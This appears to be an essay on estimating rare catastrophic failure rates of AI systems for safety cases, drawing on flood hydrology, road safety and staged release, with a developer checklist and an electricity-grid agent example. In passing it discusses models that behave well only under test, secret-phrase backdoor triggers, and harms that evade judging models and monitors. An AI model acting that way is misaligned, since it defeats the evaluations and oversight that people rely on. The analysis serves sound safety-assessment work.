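Hydrologists have argued about mechanisms for decades. A river that usually floods after snowmelt may have its worst flood after a tropical storm, and a curve fitted to a century of snowmelt floods contains no information about the storm. In *Improbable Probabilities of Extreme Floods and Droughts* (1997), Vít Klemeš argued that most methods of estimating the probabilities of these extremes are only interpolation formulas, and that such a formula, "when used for extrapolation, may be an extremely unreliable and dangerous tool". In *Tall Tales about Tails of Hydrological Distributions. I*, he disputed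 the claim that more refined mathematics had made extrapolated tails more accurate or credible than those produced by the empirical methods of 50 years earlier.

Later work on floods gives some support to his caution. *Understanding Heavy Tails of Flood Peak Distributions* (2022) reports that flood peaks often have heavier tails than the commonly used distributions, whose tails are exponential in the limit, and that it is very hard to predict how heavy a tail will be. Engineers who ignore a heavy tail may build dikes too low. The Gumbel-tail method for AI also assumes an exponential tail.

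Still, a country that builds dikes has to extrapolate. The strictest Dutch standard allows one flood in 100,000 years, a period far longer than any river record. But engineers can check the extrapolated curve against physical limits, such as how much rain can fall and how much water a valley can carry. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a model fails, so Klemeš's objection applies more strongly to them.

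A developer could try to make the evaluation large enough to include every relevant failure mode. In a deployment of 100 million queries, a mode that accounts for one query in 100 million is more likely than not to appear. An evaluation would need 300 million queries for a 95% chance of including it, which is as many as the developer would need to show a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ by counting alone. A fitted tail allows a much smaller evaluation only if the developer has another reason to believe that no dangerous mode is missing.

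A model that behaves differently under test creates a more serious version of the same problem. If it misbehaves only when it is confident that a situation is real, the evaluation scores reflect only its good behaviour, and the conditions they miss may make up most of the deployment. More test queries won't help unless they are realistic enough to pass as real, which is harder to achieve for agents than for ordinary chat. The scores may also be too low because, as Angell and colleagues warn, a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that the judging model doesn't detect. Counting failures has these weaknesses too, but extrapolating from a fitted tail extends the errors into a range where no measurement can reveal them.

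### The same inputs in testing and in use

Klemeš also pointed out that flood statistics assume rivers behave the same way over time. New buildings or a changing climate can violate this assumption. Unlike floods, a model's failures can also come from attackers who search for its weakest points.

A very small change in the inputs can ruin a tail forecast. Suppose that after release, one query in 10,000 uses a new attack that was missing from the evaluation. The queries in testing and in use are still 99.99% alike, and most averages would hardly change. But a deployment of 100 million queries would contain 10,000 of these attacks, and they could easily determine the highest risk. Schwarzer and Niekum proved more generally that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard measures of distance and still have extreme scores that differ by any amount once the deployment is large enough.

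A test of changed inputs in the password game drew the evaluation prompts only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the others. The forecast's squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Training on the same kind of split improved the forecast about 59-fold, almost as much as when the inputs matched. But that training required samples of the deployment prompts, and nobody has samples of attacks invented after release.

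Updating the forecast after release reduces this problem. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* adds that a developer can use the incoming data to test whether the highest scores have reached the extreme tail. Updating works if risk builds up over many queries, but it doesn't help if the first user of a new attack succeeds immediately. A developer facing capable adversaries therefore needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the forecast.

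### A continuous path to the catastrophe

Road safety has one of the strongest cases for extrapolation. Two cars can't collide unless the gap between them shrinks to zero, so near misses and crashes lie on one physical scale. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how researchers measure near misses with cameras, drones or the sensors on self-driving cars. They fit a distribution to the tail of a measure such as time to collision, which is the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course. They then extend that distribution to the point of impact. Anis and colleagues used this method to estimate crash risk on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

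Extreme value theory has had mixed results when checked against real crashes, although *Extreme Value Analysis*, a chapter from the US National Academies Press, calls it a robust way to estimate the tails of crash margins. When researchers applied the method to right-angle collisions at twelve junctions with traffic lights, the estimates for seven of them fell within the range expected from the crash record. That is encouraging for a method that uses no crash data, but a safety case would need a better success rate.

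*Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (2017) argues that nobody can trust estimates of collision frequency until their precision has been checked, and uses a 250,000-kilometre field test to check it. At the American rate of fatal accidents, we would expect about 0.002 of them over that distance. The test can therefore help check forecasts of common collisions, but not of fatal ones.

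Even on the road, near misses and crashes don't always lie on one continuous scale. A driver who brakes hard and stops a metre short was paying attention, but a driver who crashes may never have braked. Near misses between cars also reveal little about crashes in which a car leaves the road and hits a barrier. In 2026, Anis and colleagues added near misses with roadside infrastructure to their model. They could do this because they knew the model lacked them.

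An elicitation probability is in one way a better score than time to collision, because it directly measures the chance of the specified behaviour, whereas a short time to collision is only a sign of danger. But the specified behaviour may be a proxy for the catastrophe, such as writing a sentence about a dangerous chemical, and there is no similar score for the steps between that behaviour and mass deaths.

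Some catastrophes may have no measurable precursor. Suppose a model causes harm only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. The elicitation probability might be 10⁻³⁰ for every prompt without the phrase and close to 1 for every prompt with it. A line fitted to prompts without the phrase would describe tiny differences between harmless prompts. Scores for single agents could also miss a catastrophe that requires many agents to act together, as agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

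A developer can partly test for continuity by studying past failures. If similar but milder prompts had raised the elicitation probability before each failure, the score would have given warning. If most known failures appeared suddenly, the developer shouldn't expect unknown ones to be different.

### A checklist for developers and reviewers

A forecast that fails any of the following checks shouldn't support a safety claim, though none of the checks can prove that a tail continues as extrapolated.

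1. Fit the tail above several thresholds. If the limiting formula applies, the forecast should stay roughly the same as the threshold rises. Schwarzer and Niekum tried this on WildChat with 5,000 conversations for the fit and 50,000 for the deployment. For the length of replies, a line through the top ten scores gave forecasts that were too high on average, while a line through the top 500 gave forecasts that were too low. For the average improbability of each token, the forecast was too high with ten scores and about six times further off with 500. A stable forecast is a better sign, but it could still miss a rare failure mode, because a mode absent from the evaluation is absent above every threshold.

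2. Forecast a larger set of held-out data. With 100,000 scored queries, a developer can fit the tail to 1,000 and forecast the worst of the other 99,000. It is important to repeat this with many random splits and record how often the forecast is too low. For one password, Schwarzer and Niekum's forecast was wrong by ten orders of magnitude on one split, but the typical error over 200 splits was about five. Random splits put the same kinds of query on both sides, so the developer should also leave out one kind at a time, for example all prompts in a certain language, and forecast the risk with that kind included.

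3. Compare different tail families. At a minimum, the developer should fit an exponential tail and a generalized Pareto tail with a free shape parameter. If both fit the data but only one meets the target, the data don't settle the question. The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of curve. In road safety, *A cross-comparison of different extreme value modeling techniques* (2024) found that the performance of the two main extreme-value methods varied with the measure of near misses.

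A stronger check is to compare the fitted tail with a different kind of extrapolation. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) starts with a fine-tuned model and reverses the effect of fine-tuning on its outputs until a rare failure becomes common. On a logarithmic scale, the failure rates follow a straight line that bends as failures become very common. The method measures the rate before the bend and extrapolates from it to estimate the rare rate. If this estimate and the fitted tail disagree by orders of magnitude, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree, that is stronger evidence than agreement between two curves fitted to the same scores.

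4. Search for separate failure modes. The developer should sort the highest-scoring queries by cause and check whether one cause accounts for most of them, since a single line through several causes may not describe any of them. Good–Turing estimates can indicate how many failures have causes that the tests missed. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) offers a way to search on a limited budget. It tests many prompts a few times, then uses the results and the similarities between prompts to choose which ones to test again. When a search finds a new mode, the developer still has to measure how often it occurs in real use and add its risk separately.

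5. State how far the extrapolation may go. No theorem supplies this distance, so it has to come from tests, which in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* stopped at 1,000 times the size of the evaluation. A reasonable rule is to extrapolate no further, as a multiple of the evaluation, than the held-out tests did with the same kind of query. If a developer has successfully forecast 100,000 queries from 1,000, a new forecast from all 100,000 could then cover at most ten million. This is still a leap of faith, because the tail may change shape between 100,000 and ten million. Beyond the stated distance, the developer should collect more data, release the model in stages or rely on another argument.

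## Stating the estimate and its uncertainty in the safety case

A reviewer needs to know what a failure rate covers and how the developer arrived at it. In the running example, the developer tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe over 100 million actions, or 10⁻¹¹ per action. Suppose the system is an agent that helps engineers run an electricity grid, and the catastrophe is a command that leaves a city without power for more than a day.

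### A bad claim and a better one

The developer might write:

> Extensive testing shows that the agent's catastrophic failure rate is below one in 100 billion.

This statement leaves out the definition of a catastrophic failure, the unit of the rate, the confidence level, and whether the monitor was on. Supporting the figure from test counts alone would take about 300 billion tests without a failure, so the developer presumably multiplied or extrapolated to get it, but a reviewer can't tell which.

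A better claim would be:

> With 90% confidence, the chance that the agent's commands leave a city without power for more than a day is at most one in 1,000 over the first 100 million actions. This applies to the current version of the agent, when trained grid engineers use it with the monitor on.

A table should then give the basis for each part. The figures here are invented.

| Quantity | Upper limit | Evidence | Basis |
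|---|---|---|---|
| Agent attempts a harmful command | 10⁻⁸ per action | No attempts in 300 million simulated actions | Measured, 95% confidence |
| Monitor misses the command | One in 1,000 | No misses in 3,000 staged attempts | Measured, 95% confidence |
| Exposure | 100 million actions | Software stops the agent at the limit | Enforced |

Multiplying the three limits gives one in 1,000. The two measured limits each hold with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. Raising this joint confidence to 95% would take about 23% more tests of each kind.

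The developer also has to list the assumptions behind the estimate. It assumes that simulated actions match real ones, that the agent behaves the same way in a simulation as in use, that the grader recognises every attempt, and that the staged attempts are as hard for the monitor to catch as the agent's own would be. The last is the most doubtful, because the agent made no attempts in testing and the testers had to invent all 3,000. If they left out misleading documents that fool both the agent and the monitor, the true miss rate could be 1.1%, as in the earlier example of shared failures, and the risk could be eleven times the tolerated level.

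If the developer had replaced the first row with a forecast from a fitted tail, that row's basis would be "extrapolated". The developer would then need to state how far beyond the data the forecast reached and how often forecasts on held-out data were too low. The final figure would also count as extrapolated, because it would be the product of an extrapolated rate and a measured one.

A developer can make a strong claim, such as "the system poses no cyber risk", or a weaker one that the probability of a stated amount of harm is below some limit. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that the weaker claim may deserve more confidence.

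### When the calculation itself may be wrong

The 90% in the better claim covers only bad luck in sampling. It doesn't cover the chance that an assumption is false or that someone made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk given that the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound:

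P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates a risk of 10⁻⁹. There is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The risk is about 1,000 times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Lowering the calculated risk to 10⁻¹² would make almost no difference.

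A developer should apply the formula to the whole deployment, not to each action, because one flaw can affect every action at once. In the grid example, a 1% chance that the argument is flawed and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it is would add another one in 1,000 to the risk, bringing the total to about twice the tolerated level.

When the calculated risk is one in a billion, doubt about the argument will usually raise the estimate, because almost any alternative is higher. In principle, doubt could also lower it.

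Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. For a fitted tail, the theory is that extreme scores approach a limiting distribution, and the model might be a straight line through the ten highest scores. The misprinted sign in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* would cause a calculation error for anyone who copied the equation. Experts make errors of these kinds even when they know the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7.

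A safety analysis for an American particle collider put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument, so an error rate of only one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. The collider had been running for five years when two other researchers noticed that the analysis treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been around to observe its destruction. Their corrected upper limit on the risk was lower than the original one, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

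### Whether the extra inputs are guesses

Both one in 1,000 figures are guesses, and Ord and colleagues accept that accurate values are very unlikely to be available. But leaving out the second term is also a guess, because it assumes that the argument cannot be wrong or that a flaw could never matter. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that risk managers commonly have to use imprecise and contested probabilities from experts, because doing nothing is also a choice.

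Records of past errors can make the guess less arbitrary. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many seriously flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. The estimate is for biomedical papers, however, and a safety case with hostile reviewers might be more or less likely to be flawed.

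The developer can also use the formula to work backwards from the tolerated risk. If half the tolerated one in 1,000 goes to the calculated risk, 0.05% remains for flaws. With a 1% chance of a flaw, the risk of catastrophe given a flaw can be at most 5%. The developer has to argue for that 5%, which is easier to discuss than a single number for the whole risk. To leave 0.05% for flaws, it would also have to halve the calculated risk, for example by running 600 million simulated actions instead of 300 million.

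In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and how badly, to get better inputs for formulas like this one. Frontier AI has little such history, so for now developers will have to use figures from other fields or assume worst-case values.

### Ways to reduce the remaining doubt

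A backup claim limits the damage if the main claim is wrong. Strigini (2025) gives an example with a 90% chance that the failure rate is 10⁻⁷ and a 10% chance that it is 10⁻², which averages about 10⁻³. He points out that a safety analysis often contains unused material that could support a weaker claim, such as a rate of 10⁻⁴. If this weaker claim were certain, the average would fall to about 10⁻⁵. If it also had a 10% chance of being wrong, the average would be about 10⁻⁴, still a tenfold improvement.

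Independent evidence helps for a similar reason. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for using three arguments in sequence. Any black holes the collider produced should decay. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones without doing harm. If both arguments failed, the survival of dense stars would still limit how fast a black hole could grow.

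A second line of evidence adds more when it is likely to catch errors in the first. Suppose a developer is 90% confident in a claim, and a second test would pass 95% of the time if the claim were true. If the test would pass only 10% of the time when the claim is false, a pass cuts the doubt from 10% to about 1.2%. But if the test shares most of the first line's errors, and would pass 80% of the time even when the claim is false, a pass cuts the doubt only to 8.6%. A failure count and a fitted tail from the same evaluation set both miss the failure modes absent from that set, and they often rely on the same grader. Red-teaming by outsiders with their own prompts and grader would probably add more.

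Safety margins are simpler and work well against errors of known size, but they don't cover a wrong theory or a missing cause of failure. Analysts who try to use poor data conservatively can also reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found this with logs that record a mistake by a car's safety monitor but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger.

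The developer can also claim separately that it has reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable. It can support this claim by comparing designs and safeguards during development to show that further improvements would cost too much for what they achieve. But to show that the system meets the target failure rate, the developer needs tests on cases it didn't use to build or tune the system. Keeping the two claims separate prevents a long list of safeguards from being treated as a substitute for an estimated failure rate, though the safeguards may still limit the harm if the estimate is wrong.

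### Putting a number on confidence

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in part of a safety case for cyber misuse. That part concerned whether a company could detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its AI offline within seven days. They used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, in which developers set out a logical argument, search for reasons it might be wrong, and then assess the remaining doubts.

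The argument had seven components, including an assumption that the company would move from one step to the next without delay. With illustrative confidence levels of 60%, 90% and 80% in the evidence for the three main steps, and some doubt about the other components, multiplying everything gave 20% confidence overall. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gave zero. To reach 95% overall, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component:

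0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993

Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult, and a full safety case would have many more components. Their calculation assumes that every component is necessary and independent, so backup arguments could improve the result.

Many practitioners distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend using the results for comparison, for example to find the weakest part of an argument, rather than as absolute probabilities. That seems right, but even rough numbers can reveal a large gap between the doubt in a safety case and the risk it tolerates. If the grid developer is 99% sure of each of its four assumptions, its total doubt could be as high as 4%. The chance of catastrophe when an assumption fails would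 then have to be at most 2.5% to keep the risk from that doubt alone within the tolerated one in 1,000.

### Releasing the system in stages

Some doubts about a system's safety will remain until people use it. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which only large-scale use can resolve the uncertainty about a car's safety, but that uncertainty is a reason not to allow it. Staged release eases the problem by requiring confidence only in the system's safety over the next period. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of a new aircraft. Flight tests can't support a claim about all the flights the type will ever make, but they may support one about a small fleet's first six months. Safe operation in those months then supports a claim about the next six, with a larger fleet.

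Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, worked out how much further exposure a safe record can support. The assessor starts with some confidence P that the system has no dangerous fault, and makes the worst possible assumption about the rest (a form of conservative Bayesian inference). If the planned exposure is k times the past exposure, the chance of an accident is at most the largest value of

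(1 − P)(y − y^(k+1)) ÷ (P + (1 − P)y)

where y is the chance that a faulty system would have got through the past exposure without an accident. The assessor uses whichever y gives the worst result.

With 92% prior confidence and a requirement of 95% confidence in no accident, k is about five, meaning that the permitted future exposure is about five times the past accident-free exposure. After two safe months with a fixed fleet, the operator could continue for another ten. If the fleet grows linearly from zero, it uses up the permitted exposure faster, and the operator could continue for only about 1.45 times as long as it has already run.

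The grid developer has a much stricter requirement of 99.9%. The table applies the same formula to both requirements.

| Planned exposure compared with past exposure | Prior confidence needed for 95% | Prior confidence needed for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 29% | 97% |
| Equal | 82% | 99.6% |
| Five times | 92% | 99.8% |

After ten million safe actions, the developer could allow another ten million only if it had been 99.6% sure beforehand that the agent had no dangerous fault. Staged release therefore helps much more with moderate targets than with extreme ones. The developer also has to divide the tolerated risk among the stages.

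High prior confidence is hard to justify. Bishop and colleagues recall that early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, despite expensive development. They expect their method to suit simple vehicles in controlled places such as mines, but to suit self-driving cars on public roads only during early operation. A language model is closer to the self-driving car, because an assessor can claim at most that its failure rate is very low. The estimate then can't fall below the claimed rate, however long the system runs safely.

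The method also requires the system and its use to stay the same, but AI developers update their models often. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) shows how far old evidence might carry over when an assessor is 90% confident that the new conditions are no worse. In its example, 200 safe trials in the new conditions gave 84% confidence that the system met its target. Adding 1,000 safe trials from the old conditions raised this to about 90%. More old trials would have added very little, because the assessor's prior beliefs limited the gain.

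Staged release also needs failures that give some warning or do limited harm at small scale. Bloomfield and Rushby note that learning from failure and recovering does not directly apply to truly existential risks, though early warnings and near misses may still be useful. If the agent could cause the blackout with its first command, a small release would make a catastrophe less likely but no less severe.

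### What should withdraw the safety case

The developer should decide before release which observations would lead it to withdraw the safety case, and one blackout is enough. In the simple form of Bishop and colleagues' method, a single accident removes all confidence, because the method depends on the chance that the system has no dangerous fault. They think this is reasonable early on, since an accident soon after release would be very unlikely if the system met the target.

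The developer also needs stopping conditions based on near misses, because waiting for a catastrophe would be reckless. The safety case allows one attempted command per 100 million actions. If the monitor blocks an attempt within the first million actions, the developer should stop the agent and investigate, because the chance of that under the claimed rate was at most 1%. Four attempts over the full 100 million would have had about a 2% chance. Any harmful command that gets past the monitor should also stop the release, even if an engineer prevents the damage.

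The developer might also discover that the agent recognises simulations, that the grader misses a kind of attack, or that customers have connected the agent to equipment outside the stated scope. Any of these would show that an assumption behind the claim is false, so the claim would no longer apply even if no harmful command had been recorded.

After a repair, the developer can't simply resume the old count. It needs new tests, or a separate argument that the repaired agent is at least as safe as the old one.

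### When the evidence falls short of the target

Suppose the developer can run only three million simulated actions, and none contains a harmful attempt. The upper limit on attempts is then 10⁻⁶ per action. With the monitor, the limit falls to 10⁻⁹, so the risk over 100 million actions could be as high as 10%. The true risk may be far lower, but the developer hasn't demonstrated that. The safety case should report the 10% limit and conclude that the evidence doesn't support the full deployment.

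The estimate might support a smaller deployment. At 10⁻⁹ per action, one million actions would carry a risk of at most one in 1,000, if the assumptions hold and none of the tolerated risk is reserved for the possibility that the argument is flawed. This would use up the whole tolerated risk, so the developer would need to stop there or limit the first stage further. The developer could also have the agent propose commands to an engineer instead of sending them itself. The safety case would then depend on how reliably engineers reject dangerous proposals, which the developer would have to measure.

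A developer can also rely on the quality of its development process. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation regulators accept compliance with strict development standards instead of requiring statistical proof that design faults are rare enough. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both good development and independent checks that include statistical testing, though usually for systems with less extreme targets. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no equivalent standard for how much assurance is enough. Good practice can strengthen a developer's case, but it can't yet replace the missing statistical evidence.

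The developer may still want to release the agent to all its customers, perhaps because a delay would be costly. It would then be accepting a risk that, on its own evidence, could be as high as one in ten, when it had promised one in 1,000. The safety case should record who made that decision and why, and keep the original target unchanged.
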